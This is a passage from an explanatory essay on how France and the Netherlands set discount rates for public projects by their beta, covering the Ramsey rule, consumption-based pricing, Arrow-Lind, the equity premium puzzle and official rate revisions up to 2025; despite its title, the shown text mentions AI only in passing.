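# Discounting public projects by their link to economic growth: the French and Dutch rules, and what they imply for AI safety

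## Why a project's link to the economy changes its discount rate

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a road, a dike or a new regulation is worth its cost. Analysts list all the measure's effects on the country's people, put a money value on each (travel time, health and clean air as well as income) and compare the gains with the costs. The costs usually come early and the benefits arrive over decades, so analysts use a discount rate to compare euros from different years. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which they scale down a future benefit or cost. The reduced amount is its present value, and a project passes if the present value of its benefits exceeds that of its costs.

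The choice of discount rate alone can determine the result. Gollier and Hammitt (2014) point out in *The long run discount rate controversy* that one million dollars due in 200 years is worth 137,000 dollars today at a rate of 1 percent and about one dollar at 7 percent. Both rates are within the range that experts have proposed.

Most governments that publish a discount rate apply the same one to every kind of project. France and the Netherlands let the rate depend on how closely a project's benefits move with the national economy. Benefits that arrive in good times get a higher rate. In theory, benefits that arrive in a disaster should get a lower rate, perhaps a negative one. This would matter a great deal for measures against catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. The reasoning draws on welfare economics and finance, and it starts with a benefit that carries no risk.

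### The rate for a safe benefit

The British mathematician Frank Ramsey derived the core of the standard formula in 1928, and later economists added a term for uncertainty. The Werkgroep discontovoet (2025), the working group that advises the Dutch government on its discount rates, writes the extended Ramsey rule as

r = δ + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)σ²

Here r is the risk-free rate, δ is impatience, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per head, and σ² is the variance of that growth. Risk aversion, γ, determines how fast the value of an extra euro falls as people grow richer.

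Impatience (δ) is the weight a society takes off people's well-being merely because it lies in the future. Whether a government should have any is a moral question. Ramsey thought it should not. Gollier and Hammitt agree, because a positive δ penalises people for their date of birth, which the two find as unacceptable as penalising people for their skin colour or sex. Many people are impatient with their own money, but giving little weight to their own old age does not entitle them to do the same with other people's lives.

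Growth enters the discount rate through the term γg. If our descendants will be richer than we are, investing for them moves consumption from poorer people to richer ones, so a project has to earn a return that makes up for this. In the usual model, the value of an extra euro is proportional to c^−γ, where c is consumption. With γ = 2, someone who consumes twice as much as their neighbour benefits a quarter as much from an extra euro. Society should then be ready to take up to 4 euros from the richer of the two to give 1 euro to the poorer. With γ = 4, it should be ready to take up to 16. Gollier and Hammitt report a loose consensus for values between 1 and 4, with 2 as the usual reference. With γ = 2 and growth of 2 percent a year, about the Western average over the last two centuries, γg is 4 percent.

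The last term, precaution, lowers the rate. Nobody knows how rich people will be in fifty years. An extra euro gains more value if they turn out poor than it loses if they turn out rich, so uncertainty about growth raises the value of a benefit that is certain to arrive. The effect is small if the only uncertainty is ordinary year-to-year variation. With a standard deviation of 3 percent in yearly growth, Gollier and Hammitt get a reduction of 0.27 percentage points, which lowers the rate from 4 percent to 3.73 percent. The Werkgroep discontovoet uses a standard deviation of 3.6 percent in its example and subtracts a little under 0.4 points.

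The same γ measures dislike of inequality between generations and dislike of risk, and it also governs prudence about an uncertain future, as Gollier (2022) noted in *L'évaluation ex ante en situation d'incertitude*, a lecture at the French finance ministry. It is not obvious that one number should fit all three, and some later models use separate ones.

### Good times and bad times

In practice the benefit itself is uncertain, and its value depends on whether it comes when consumption is high or low. Suppose consumption will be either 120 or 80, with equal chance, and γ is 2. One project pays 10 only if consumption is 120, and another pays 10 only if consumption is 80, so both have an expected benefit of 5.

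Both projects have an expected benefit of 5 euros, but their values differ once each payment is converted into euros as valued by someone with a consumption of 100. At a consumption of 120, an extra euro is worth (120/100)^−2, or about 0.69 of those euros. At 80, it is worth (80/100)^−2, or about 1.56. The project that pays in good times is therefore worth ½ × 10 × 0.69, or about 3.5, and the one that pays in bad times is worth ½ × 10 × 1.56, or about 7.8.

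The same sum works for less extreme projects. Every row below has an expected benefit of 5.

| Benefit if consumption is 120 | Benefit if consumption is 80 | Worth, measured at consumption of 100 | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.5 | none |
| 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.1 | −1 |
| 0 | 10 | 7.8 | none |

A sure benefit of 5 is worth 5.6, again because of the precaution effect. The bad-times project is worth about 2.2 more than that. This difference is its insurance value, the extra value a benefit has because it arrives when people are poor.

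Beta, in the last column, is the percentage change in a project's benefit when aggregate consumption (everything a country's people consume in a year) is one percent higher. A benefit of 6 or 4 moves in proportion to consumption, so its beta is one. A benefit of 4 or 6 moves in inverse proportion, so its beta is minus one. The all-or-nothing projects have no beta in this sense, because no percentage increase takes a benefit from zero to ten. This matters because a measure that helps only in a disaster looks much like the project in the bottom row.

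Beta also differs from risk in the everyday sense. A tunnel may run into bad rock and cost twice the estimate, but if the rock has nothing to do with the business cycle, this uncertainty adds nothing to the project's beta. In *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, Gollier (2025) estimated betas for 49 American industries by comparing their yearly share returns from 1930 to 2018 with growth in output per head. The estimates were 0.02 for healthcare, 0.36 for agriculture, 1.44 for transportation and 2.15 for real estate, and none of the 49 was negative. But share returns measure what owners earn, and a hospital's value to its patients may behave quite differently. In the 2022 lecture, Gollier listed intensive-care beds, strategic oil and gas reserves, military defence and hurricane protection among the projects with insurance value, and transport and electricity infrastructure among those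 without it.

### From beta to a project's own rate

The consumption-based asset pricing model, which Mark Rubinstein, Robert Lucas and Douglas Breeden developed in the late 1970s, generalizes the example into a formula. Gollier and Hammitt give a short derivation. It assumes that the benefit B in year t equals consumption raised to the power β, multiplied by random noise that averages one and is independent of the economy. It also assumes that the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed, with a variance that grows by σ² each year.

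The first step is to find the certain payment P in year t that would be as good as the uncertain benefit. Weighting each outcome by the value of an extra euro in it gives

P = E[B × c^−γ] / E[c^−γ]

where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. Under the normal distribution these averages have a simple form. The terms for average growth cancel, the variance terms leave −βγσ²t, and so P equals the expected benefit times exp(−βγσ²t). Since P is certain, the risk-free rate r applies to it. The result is

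present value = E[B] × exp(−(r + βγσ²)t)

An analyst can thus discount the expected benefit at r + β × γσ². The risk premium, γσ², is the amount to add to the risk-free rate r for a project with a beta of one. For a project with a beta of one half, the analyst adds half the premium. A negative beta lowers the discount rate below the risk-free rate. If the reduction is larger than the risk-free rate itself, the discount rate is negative, and a distant benefit counts for more than its expected amount.

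The table allows a rough check of the formula. Log consumption has a variance of about 0.041, so the formula gives a premium of 8.2 percent for the single period. The project with a beta of one is worth 7.7 percent less than a sure payoff of 5 (before rounding), which corresponds to a rate of 8.0 percent.

The Werkgroep discontovoet shows that when γ = 2, the risk premium for a project with a beta of one cancels the precautionary reduction in the discount rate, once one allows for the small effect of variance on average growth. Uncertainty about the economy therefore doesn't change the rate for an average project. It only makes rates differ between projects with different betas, and a government that uses one rate for all projects ignores those differences.

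The discount rate can also depend on the horizon. In the simplest model, each year's growth is independent of the last, and the risk-free rate and the premium are the same at every horizon. If bad shocks tend to persist, or if nobody knows the long-run trend, uncertainty about consumption grows faster with the horizon than in that model. In one of Gollier and Hammitt's illustrations, trend growth is equally likely to be 0 or 4 percent. The risk-free rate then falls from 3.8 percent at short horizons towards −0.2 percent at very long ones, while the premium rises. For an average project, these changes largely offset each other, at least when γ is near 2. For a project with a negative beta, both lower the discount rate, because a larger premium means a larger deduction.

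### Spreading the risk over all taxpayers

However, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a state need not account for risk, and economists have since used their argument to defend a single, low discount rate for public projects.

Suppose a project is equally likely to gain or lose 100 million euros, and 100,000 people share the result equally, each with a consumption of 20,000 euros. Each person stands to gain or lose 1,000 euros. With γ = 2, each would pay about 50 euros to avoid the gamble, or 5 million euros in all. If 10 million taxpayers share the same project, each stands to gain or lose 10 euros and would pay half a cent to avoid the gamble, or 50,000 euros in all. The cost of risk per person falls with the square of the stake, so sharing the project among 100 times as many people divides the total cost of risk by 100. With enough taxpayers, that total becomes negligible.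 Arrow and Lind stressed, in a passage that Gardner (1979) quotes in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, that this happens because each project's risk is spread over many people. It does not depend on the state having many projects whose gains and losses average out.

The arithmetic holds only if the project's returns are unrelated to taxpayers' other income. Arrow and Lind state this condition in their paper, where returns must be "independent of other components of national income" (quoted by Gollier). They thought this a reasonable assumption for a wide range of public investments. Gollier and Hammitt call that a logical mistake, because general economic activity affects the benefits of most public projects; for example, fewer people drive to work on a new motorway in a recession.

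If a project pays off in booms, each of the 10 million taxpayers receives a small share when the rest of their income is also up. This timing lowers the value of each share by an amount proportional to the share's size, not to its square. Dividing the project among a hundred times as many people therefore makes each person's loss a hundred times smaller but leaves the total unchanged. Nobody in the country is unaffected by the recession, so nobody there can take over the risk. The values of 3.5 and 7.8 in the example already assume perfect spreading, since they apply to payments too small to change anyone's consumption noticeably.

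Foldes and Rees pointed out a separate problem in *A note on the Arrow-Lind theorem* (1977). The proof assumes that a project doesn't affect tax revenue, but many projects do. An irrigation scheme, for example, raises farmers' incomes and therefore the tax they pay. The assumption that a project's benefits are independent of the economy has turned out to be the more important weakness. Baumstark and Gollier (2014) accept the theorem for benefits that are unrelated to the economy and widely shared. In their view, its influence went well beyond that case, which lowered the discount rate for risky public projects and so helped the public sector expand.

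### How large the premium should be

The reply to Arrow and Lind shows that the cost of shared risk does not vanish, but in the simple model it is tiny. With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of 3 percent, γσ² is 0.18 percent a year. Risk would then reduce the value of a benefit fifty years away with a beta of one by about 9 percent, which is less than the error in most traffic forecasts.

Financial markets put a far higher price on risk. *The Equity Premium* (Mehra and Prescott, 1985) compared American shares with short-term, nearly riskless debt from 1889 to 1978. After inflation, shares returned 6.98 percent a year on average and the safe debt 0.80 percent, a premium of 6.18 points. Mehra and Prescott then built a model economy in which consumption growth had the same average, variance and year-to-year correlation as in the United States. They tried every γ up to 10 and every degree of impatience,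 keeping only the combinations that gave a safe return between 0 and 4 percent. The largest premium the model produced was 0.35 points, and the gap between this and the observed premium is called the equity premium puzzle.

Raising γ does not close the gap. With a γ of 10 and American figures for growth and its variance, the formulas above give a premium of 1.3 percent, which is still far too low. They also give a risk-free rate near 11 percent, when savers actually accepted less than 1 percent. People so averse to differences in consumption would hardly save for a richer future at such low returns.

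Part of the gap arises because shares react more strongly to the economy than consumption does. With a beta of about 3, which Gollier takes from earlier work, an equity premium of 6.6 percent corresponds to 2.2 percent for a beta of one. That is still twelve times the 0.18 percent that the simple model yields. The size of the premium determines how much beta affects a project's value. If two benefits fifty years away have the same expected size, but one has a beta of minus one and the other a beta of one, the countercyclical benefit is worth 1.2 times as much as the other at a premium of 0.18 percent, and nine times as much at 2.2 percent.

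Some economists have tried to repair the model by changing its preferences. For example, they use separate parameters for aversion to risk and aversion to inequality, or assume that people get used to a standard of living, so that any fall hurts more. Others change the risk, allowing for fat tails in the distribution of growth or for rare economic disasters, which can raise the premium to 3 percent or more.

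Spackman (2021), in *Social discounting and the equity premium*, draws the opposite lesson, that the simple model is about right for public projects and the anomaly is in the stock market. The explanations he reviews include limits on borrowing and investors who check their portfolios every year and feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. People who use a public service have no portfolio of it to check. This is a good reason not to use the return on shares directly as a public discount rate. The argument is weaker if rare disasters explain the anomaly, because an economic collapse harms people who use public services as well as shareholders.

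Spackman also objects to putting the cost of risk into a yearly rate. He argues that users of public services bear this cost as a small reduction in what the benefit is worth to them, and that this reduction does not grow exponentially over time. Whether he is right depends on how the economy grows. If booms and slumps are temporary departures from a known trend, consumption in fifty years is hardly more uncertain than consumption in five, and a single deduction is enough. In the consumption-based model, every shock permanently changes the level of consumption, so uncertainty grows each year and the deduction has to grow with it. The long-run trend is poorly known, which favours including risk in the yearly rate for distant benefits but does not show what that rate should be.

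In 2022, Gollier and two colleagues surveyed about 1,000 experts, and three quarters recommended adjusting a project's discount rate for its risk. Gollier told the audience at the ministry that the adjustments they recommended were small.

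## France: from the Quinet report to a rate of 1.2 percent plus 2 percent times beta

France used a single discount rate of 8 percent from 1985 until the mid-2000s. The Commissariat général du Plan, then the state's planning agency, had estimated the return on industrial capital at 6 percent and added 2 points so that public investments would not displace private ones with a higher return. The 2 points did not reflect the risk of any particular project. At 8 percent, a benefit of 100 million euros due in 30 years is worth about 10 million today. Government auditors objected in 2003 that the rate was causing many long-lived investments to be rejected, according to *Guide de l’évaluation socioéconomique des investissements publics*, the official handbook for appraisers (Gostner and Ni, 2023).

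In *Révision du taux d'actualisation des investissements publics* (Lebègue, 2005), an expert group under Daniel Lebègue halved the rate to 4 percent for the first 30 years, with a gradual decline to 2 percent at very long horizons. The group used the Ramsey rule to justify these rates. At 4 percent, the same 100 million euros is worth 31 million. On risk, the group asked only that analysts account for it explicitly in each project's net present value, the present value of the benefits minus that of the costs.

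In 2011 a commission under Christian Gollier studied the risks that a state cannot spread among its taxpayers. It recommended a risk premium that would penalise projects that add to the country's collective risk and favour those that insure against it. Two years later, a commission under Émile Quinet quantified this premium.

### Quinet's formula and the single rate beside it

Quinet (2013), in *Cost benefit assessment of public investments*, recommended two formulas, one for each side of the year 2070:

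discount rate = 2.5% + β × 2% until 2070

discount rate = 1.5% + β × 3% after 2070

Beta here measures how strongly a project's benefits respond to GDP per head, which stands in for consumption. A project with a beta of one is discounted at 4.5 percent both before and after 2070. For a project with a beta of minus one, the rate is 0.5 percent until 2070 and −1.5 percent afterwards. Quinet accepted this jump because benefits after 2070 enter a typical appraisal only as a residual value.

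The commission also allowed analysts to test a variant with a risk-free rate of 3.5 percent and a premium of 1 percent. The rate for an average project is still 4.5 percent, but the rate for a project with a beta of minus one rises from 0.5 percent under the main formula to 2.5 percent. This lowers the present value of 100 million euros in 30 years from 86 million to 48 million. Quinet based the main version on a mixture of market evidence, macroeconomics and concern for later generations.

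Different parts of one project can have different betas. Quinet set a beta of 0.5 for construction costs, 1 for the value of avoided carbon emissions, and between 1.1 and 1.7 for the benefits of transport. An analyst appraising a new railway would discount construction costs at 3.5 percent, avoided emissions at 4.5 percent and the time that long-distance passengers save at 5.9 percent.

Because the system was new, Quinet asked analysts to repeat each calculation with a single rate of 4.5 percent during a transitional period, which the experts would use to study how the system worked and settle its parameters. According to Gostner and Ni, analysts rarely varied the premium in practice, and 4.5 percent remained the working rate until the next revision in 2021.

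### Correcting the benefits instead of the rate

Quinet also proposed accounting for the same risk by correcting the benefits and then discounting them at the risk-free rate. All projects were to use the premium in the discount rate, because it is easy to apply and makes them comparable. Analysts were to complement it with the correction of benefits wherever possible, particularly for large projects.

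Delache and Le Maître (2013), in *Prise en compte du risque dans l’évaluation des projets de transports*, a background study for the commission, set out the correction. If X is the benefit in some year and C is consumption, the analyst replaces the expected benefit with

E[X] × (1 − γ × cov(C, X) / (E[C] × E[X]))

The covariance, cov(C, X), is positive if the benefit tends to be large when consumption is high. In the earlier example, consumption was either 120 or 80 and γ was 2. For the project that pays 6 in good times and 4 in bad times, the covariance is 20, so the correction reduces the expected benefit of 5 by 8 percent. The exact calculation reduced it by 7.7 percent.

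The correction also works for a project that has no beta, such as the one that pays 10 in bad times and nothing in good times. Here the covariance is −100, and the formula adds 40 percent to the expected benefit, compared with an exact figure of 38 percent. The method is therefore better suited than a premium in the discount rate to measures that help only in a disaster. It requires a set of economic scenarios with probabilities and a forecast of the benefit in each.

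Delache and Le Maître tested the method on a stylised toll motorway, 55 kilometres long, beside an ordinary trunk road. With GDP growing at a certain 1.5 percent a year and a risk-free rate of 4 percent, the motorway had a net present value of 719 million euros. They then let average growth over the whole period be 0.8, 1.5 or 2.2 percent, which lowered the value to 666 million. A simulation with thousands of random draws gave 665 million, so the three scenarios were enough to represent this uncertainty. Next they added severe recessions, the worst of which was a 2 percent chance that GDP would fall by 5 percent a year for ten years. This lowered the value to 632 million, the same result as raising the discount rate from 4 to 4.43 percent.

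In Delache and Le Maître's tests, risk added 0.3 to 0.5 points to the discount rate, whereas Quinet's formula adds more than 2 points for a transport project. Part of this gap comes from the design of the tests, since the recession scenarios let GDP catch up and kept average growth at 1.5 percent. A permanent loss of income would have produced a larger risk premium. But Delache and Le Maître needed very different growth scenarios even to reach a premium of 1 percent. A premium of 2 percent is hard to derive from ordinary uncertainty about growth, as Mehra and Prescott had found with American data.

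The two also objected to giving a whole sector one beta. Traffic on a road depends on its mix of lorries and cars, energy prices and competing routes, so the link between traffic and GDP varies from road to road. If every road gets the same beta, the adjustment cannot help a ministry choose between roads.

Quinet's commission drew up templates for standard scenarios and left others to complete them. Ten years later, the templates were still unfinished. France Stratégie's *Réunion plénière du 15 mai 2023* (2023), the minutes of the government's expert committee on appraisal methods, records a working group discussing a common crisis scenario for testing the resilience of projects.

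### The 2021 revision

That committee, chaired by Roger Guesnerie, had begun to revise Quinet's figures in 2017. Real interest rates had fallen far, and forecasts of long-run French growth were lower. Both changes justified a lower risk-free rate. But the committee wanted to keep the risk premium high, because the Covid pandemic and climate change had made large economic shocks look more likely, and because a small premium would barely distinguish one project from another.

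The simple model cannot produce both. With a γ of 2, a premium of 2 percent requires yearly growth to have a variance of 1 percent. The variance for French GDP per head was 0.475 percent between 1913 and 2016, a period that included two world wars, and only 0.023 percent after 1973. The committee addressed this by adding rare disasters to the ordinary fluctuations, as the American economist Robert Barro had done.

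Several of the committee's other inputs were matters of judgment. It assumed growth of 1.15 percent a year, from an official pension forecast. The variance in that forecast was implausibly small, so the committee used the variance for 1913 to 2016, the highest of the periods it compared. Members voted on impatience, and the result was 0.435 percent. The committee also raised γ from 2 to 2.478 to keep the premium at 2 percent, as Gostner and Ni openly state. The premium was therefore as much a target as a result, and the third decimal of γ is not evidence that anyone knows French people's aversion to risk that precisely.

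In June 2021 the committee recommended, for the years up to 2070,

discount rate = 1.2% + β × 2%

This straight line approximates a curve. The relation between beta and the discount rate would be exactly straight if growth followed a normal distribution, but the possibility of disasters bends it. With a γ of 2.478, if GDP per head falls by half, an extra euro becomes worth about 5.6 times as much as before, and a benefit with a beta of −1 doubles. Such events are rare, but they carry so much weight in the valuation that the rate falls faster and faster as beta declines. The committee's model gives 4.0 percent for a beta of 2, 2.9 percent for a beta of 1, 1.3 percent for a beta of 0 and −1.1 percent for a beta of −1.

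The committee published a companion formula for the growth of the expected benefit:

yearly growth of the benefit = β × 1.15% + ½β² × 0.9%

The growth formula is meant for analysts who have estimated a benefit at today's level of income. A benefit with a beta of one grows with the economy, so the formula raises it by 1.6 percent a year. The committee chose its approximations of the discount rate and the growth rate together so that their errors would largely cancel. For a beta of 2, for example, the official discount rate is 1.2 percentage points above the model's and the official growth rate is 1 point above, leaving a net error of 0.2 points.

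An analyst who combines the official discount rate with an independent forecast of the benefits loses this protection. Gollier (2022) warned against this combination in *Taux d'actualisation intergénérationnel*, a talk at a conference on appraisal. The rate is based on a particular assumption about how uncertain growth is, and the forecast of benefits has to be based on the same one.

### What a benefit in thirty years is worth

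The table shows the present value, in millions of euros, of an expected benefit of 100 million euros received in 30 years, with the discount rate in brackets.

| Beta | Quinet's formula, 2013 | Official formula, 2021 | The curve behind the 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 (6.5%) | 22 (5.2%) | 30 (4.0%) |
| 1 | 27 (4.5%) | 39 (3.2%) | 42 (2.9%) |
| 0.5 | 36 (3.5%) | 52 (2.2%) | 52 (2.2%) |
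| 0 | 48 (2.5%) | 70 (1.2%) | 68 (1.3%) |
| −0.5 | 64 (1.5%) | 94 (0.2%) | 93 (0.2%) |
| −1 | 86 (0.5%) | 127 (−0.8%) | 141 (−1.1%) |

The revision lowered the rate by 1.3 percentage points at every beta, which raised the value of all these benefits by nearly half. A benefit with a beta of −1 is still worth a little over three times as much as one with a beta of 1, because the rate fell equally for both. The 2021 rate is negative for betas below −0.6.

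The official linear formula gives lower values than the underlying model at both ends of the table. At a beta of minus one, the formula gives 127 million euros and the model 141 million, so the simplification slightly undervalues the projects with the most insurance value.

The ratio of three to one holds for benefits of equal expected size in 30 years. Often an analyst instead knows what a benefit would be worth at today's income, and then needs the companion formula. A benefit with a beta of one grows with the economy, while one with a beta of minus one shrinks by about 0.7 percent a year as the country gets richer and needs it less. If both would be worth 100 million euros at today's income, their present values are about 62 million and 103 million euros, a ratio of 1.7. Half the insurance project's apparent advantage in the table therefore depends on the assumption that its expected benefit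 keeps up with the other project's.

### After 2070

The committee never settled what should apply after 2070. Joël Maurice, who had done most of the calculations for the 2021 formula, presented three variants for the following century (France Stratégie, *Réunion plénière du 28 juin 2022*, 2022). They differ in how uncertain trend growth is. In the least uncertain variant, growth is either 0.58 or 1.73 percent a year, and in the most uncertain it is either zero or 2.3 percent.

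| Trend growth after 2070 | Discount rate | At beta 1 | At beta −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58% or 1.73% | 0.6% + β × 2.5% | 3.1% | −1.9% |
| 0.27% or 2.03% | 0% + β × 3.0% | 3.0% | −3.0% |
| 0% or 2.30% | −0.5% + β × 3.4% | 2.9% | −3.9% |

The state's choice of variant hardly matters for an average project, but it can outweigh everything else in the appraisal of a project with a negative beta. Over the 50 years from 2070 to 2120, the mildest variant multiplies the value of a benefit with a beta of minus one by 2.6, and the most uncertain one by 7.3.

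In May 2023 Maurice proposed the mildest variant, and committee members raised two objections. The first was that the formula assumes the same beta before and after 2070, although nobody can estimate betas well even now and the structure of the economy will certainly change. The second was that rates would turn negative below a beta of −0.24 instead of −0.6. A negative rate gives the distant future priority over the present, and safe assets have rarely had a negative real return.

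The point about changing betas is the stronger one. Safe assets seldom lose value in real terms, but they have a beta of zero, at which the proposed rate is still positive. The negative rates apply to projects that act as insurance, and buyers of insurance routinely accept a negative expected return, as a household does when it pays more for fire cover than it expects to get back. It is much harder to know whether a particular public project will still act as insurance in 2120.

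The committee decided to consult its members in writing. In February 2025, the environment ministry's sustainable development office gave 3.2 percent as the rate for projects that end before 2070 and said that discussion of later years had not concluded (CGDD, 2025). The scientific council that now oversees appraisal methods also kept to 3.2 percent, endorsing an official carbon value that rises at that rate until 2060 (Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, *Avis du CS ESE sur la valeur de l’action pour le climat*, 2025). As late as September 2025, a ministry note on flood prevention described the 2021 formula as valid to 2070 and later rates as under review. It let analysts extend the formula by a few years for projects that run slightly past 2070, which does not help with projects designed to last for centuries.

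### Which betas evaluators used

Since the end of 2012, French law has required an economic appraisal whenever the state or one of its agencies makes a civil investment with more than 20 million euros of state funding. Above 100 million euros, the government also commissions an independent review. The Commissariat général à l’investissement organised these reviews, and its report *L’usage des bêtas socio-économiques dans l’évaluation socio-économique des projets d’investissements publics* (2017) looks at the first 44 projects.

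Only 13 of the 44 files contained a net present value, and 12 of those were for transport. None of the 16 hospital projects had one. Their sponsors forecast revenue and spending but did not try to value the gain to patients. Most public investment outside transport therefore still lacked the calculation that beta was meant to refine.

In transport, evaluators of rail and metro projects took their betas from Quinet's list, while those of two motorway projects left betas out. Evaluators who applied betas also reported the result at the uniform 4.5 percent, and emphasised it because it was more favourable. Across the eight projects for which the note compares the two results, the net present value with betas ranged from 13 percent of its level at 4.5 percent, for the new line 18, to 84 percent, for the southern extension of metro line 14 in Paris. For the express rail link to Charles de Gaulle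 airport, it was 62 percent.

These losses follow from the list, because transport betas are above one, which raises the discount rate on the benefits above 4.5 percent. The beta of 0.5 for construction makes little difference, since most of that money is spent at the start. It changed the building cost of the airport link by 1 percent. The investment office concluded that by publishing betas only for transport, the government had given figures and arguments only to the losers from the new system. Hospitals and schools, which might have gained, had no official figure to cite.

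A preliminary study by Pierre Féry, in the Gollier report of 2011, had already estimated a beta of 0.11 for education and −0.24 for health. The investment office asked whether someone should update these estimates. Appraisals of broadband networks, weather computers and a satellite instrument all used a discount rate of 4.5 percent. Independent reviewers of a district heating network chose a beta of 0.5 and asked for further studies to support it.

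The table sets these values beside the discount rate that each implies under the 2021 formula.

| Benefit or cost | Beta | Status | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance passengers | 1.7 | provisional official value | 4.6% |
| Rail freight | 1.4 | provisional official value | 4.0% |
| Regional passengers | 1.2 | provisional official value | 3.6% |
| Urban passengers | 1.1 | provisional official value | 3.4% |
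| Any sector without an official beta | 1 | default | 3.2% |
| Construction | 0.5 | provisional official value | 2.2% |
| Education | 0.11 | preliminary estimate, 2011 | 1.4% |
| Health | −0.24 | preliminary estimate, 2011 | 0.7% |

The 2021 revision introduced a default beta of one for most sectors, because appraisers needed a rate while a working group estimated proper betas. But this default assumes that the benefits of a hospital or a stockpile are as closely tied to growth as those of the economy on average. For a project with insurance value, it raises the discount rate when it should lower it.

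The working group had difficulty estimating betas even for transport, where the data are best. For rail traffic, its members had to separate the effect of GDP from that of fuel prices, new lines and everything else that changed over the same decades, and they lacked good data series for some of these. They also doubted whether past shocks resemble future ones. The 2022 minutes mention an alternative called stress discounting, which replaces betas with a few scenarios, including a crisis. The committee regarded it as still academic.

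In a 2022 conference talk, Gollier praised France for adjusting the discount rate to a project's risk, but said the approach had been a failure there since 2012. At the finance ministry three months later, he said that evaluators struggle to estimate betas, even though these are only income elasticities, and that they assess many projects as if beta were one. He blamed poor understanding of the method and a lack of steering. According to the investment office, sponsors who could have used official betas also did not want to show the result.

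### How France appraises projects with insurance value

Gollier's list of projects with insurance value includes hospitals, intensive-care beds, stocks of masks, strategic reserves, defence, and protection against hurricanes and earthquakes. He says the habit of setting beta to one leads France to invest too much in very risky projects and too little in safe ones, such as hospitals, strategic reserves and the planned nuclear waste repository.

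Military defence is exempt from the rule because the law covers only civil investment. Hospitals are covered, but in the first years their files contained no valuation of benefits to discount. When a file does include one, the default rate makes a large difference. An expected health benefit of 100 million euros in 30 years is worth 39 million today at the default rate of 3.2 percent, but would be worth 81 million with Féry's beta of −0.24. Gostner and Ni acknowledge that health investments are long-term and countercyclical, and criticise the old uniform rate for not accounting for this, but the default that followed does not account for it either.

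The ministry's treatment of flood defences is the best documented. Its 2018 guide assumed a beta of zero and used Quinet's risk-free rates. In *Taux d'actualisation pour les projets de prévention d'inondation*, Maurice, Ni and colleagues (2025) replaced this with a beta of one, which gives a discount rate of 3.2 percent. The damage that a dike prevents grows by 1.6 percent a year, so the analyst can discount today's figures at the difference, 1.6 percent. The group included Émile Quinet and others who had designed the national system, but they had no estimate of beta for floods either. They write that confirming the value would take a detailed study of French flood damage over time.

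The worked example is a dike that costs 400,000 euros over five years and then prevents damage of 52,000 euros a year until year 50. Its net present value is 1.19 million euros. With a beta of zero it would be 1.35 million, and with a beta of minus one about 2.06 million. At a constant 2.5 percent, roughly the old rule, it would be 0.9 million. Flood defences therefore gained from the 2025 change even though their assumed beta went up, because the lower risk-free rate and the growth in damage raised their value by more than the higher beta reduced it.

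A positive beta is also easier to defend for dikes than Gollier's list suggests. A richer country has more houses, machines and stock on its flood plains, so its dikes protect more. Most floods are also too local to lower national consumption noticeably, and the theory gives extra weight to a benefit only if it arrives when the country as a whole is poor. A stock of masks in a pandemic or an oil reserve in an embargo meets this condition, because the event that makes it valuable also lowers GDP. A river dike usually does not, although a sea wall that protects a large part of a country's economy might.

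## The Netherlands: three discount rates and no category for insurance

The Netherlands experimented with project betas before France. In 2003 a government committee on risk valuation proposed a discount rate of 4 percent plus a premium of 3 percent times beta, and wanted analysts to estimate the beta of each large project. The committee worked out one case, a high-speed railway to the east of the country. Its costs had almost no link to the economy, while its benefits had a beta of 1.8 to 2.

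KiM, the transport ministry's research institute, concluded in an annex to the 2025 report of the Werkgroep discontovoet that few analysts, if any, followed the example. KiM also describes how consultants tried in 2008 to derive betas for whole groups of projects, such as roads and airports, from the share prices of listed companies. They found no beta for some sectors, and the betas they did find were suited to commercial business plans, not cost-benefit analysis.

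The working groups that advise the cabinet have since settled for a few categories, each with a fixed rate. Cabinets have always adopted their advice.

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rate | 3% | 2.25% | 2.8% for 35 years, then 1.8% |
| Risk-free rate | 0% | −1% | 0% |
| Risk premium | 3% | 3.25% | 2.8%, then 1.8% |
| Basis for exceptions | policy field | type of cost or benefit | type of cost or benefit |
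| Low rate | 1% for analyses of fixed costs alone | 1.6% for unavoidable costs | 2.2%, then 1.4%, for unavoidable costs |
| High rate | 4.5% for infrastructure, 5% for education | 2.9% for strongly growth-dependent benefits | 4.2%, then 2.7%, for strongly growth-dependent benefits |

### From policy fields to types of cost and benefit

The first of these groups, Werkgroep Discontovoet (2015), lowered the standard rate from 5.5 to 3 percent, mainly because the real return on safe assets had fallen to about zero. For public works with high fixed costs, such as roads, energy networks and ports, it recommended 4.5 percent, which corresponds to a beta of 1.5.

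The reason was leverage, meaning that fixed costs make net benefits fall by a larger percentage than benefits do. Suppose a road yields benefits of 100 million euros a year and costs 80 million a year to keep open, regardless of traffic. If a recession lowers the benefits by 10 percent, the net benefit falls by half, from 20 million to 10 million. But the group applied the 4.5 percent rate to costs as well as benefits, which reduced the weight of the fixed costs that made the road risky. Each 100 million euros of upkeep due in 30 years counted for 27 million, compared with 41 million at the standard rate.

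The group set the discount rate for education at 5 percent, the assumed private return on an extra year of education, rather than deriving it from beta. It did so because researchers had found returns to schooling well above 3 percent and could not explain them. At 5 percent, an education measure with an average return just breaks even, and only one with a higher return passes.

The group applied the standard discount rate to both the costs and the benefits of health. It considered whether a year in good health would become more valuable as incomes rise, but kept the value constant because medical progress might increase the supply of health just as fast. It let the value of irreplaceable nature rise by 1 percent a year, which has the same effect as a discount rate of 2 percent. Both arguments, as the group summarised them, concern scarcity over time and do not depend on whether a hospital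 is worth more in a bad year than in a good one.

The 2015 report has sections on infrastructure, climate, nature, health and education, but none on flood protection. A dike seems to fit the definition of a public work with high fixed costs, although the group's summary does not list dikes among its examples. At 4.5 percent, preventing 100 million euros of flood damage 30 years from now would count as 27 million today. But the leverage argument does not fit dikes well, because a dike protects the land behind it whether or not there is a recession.

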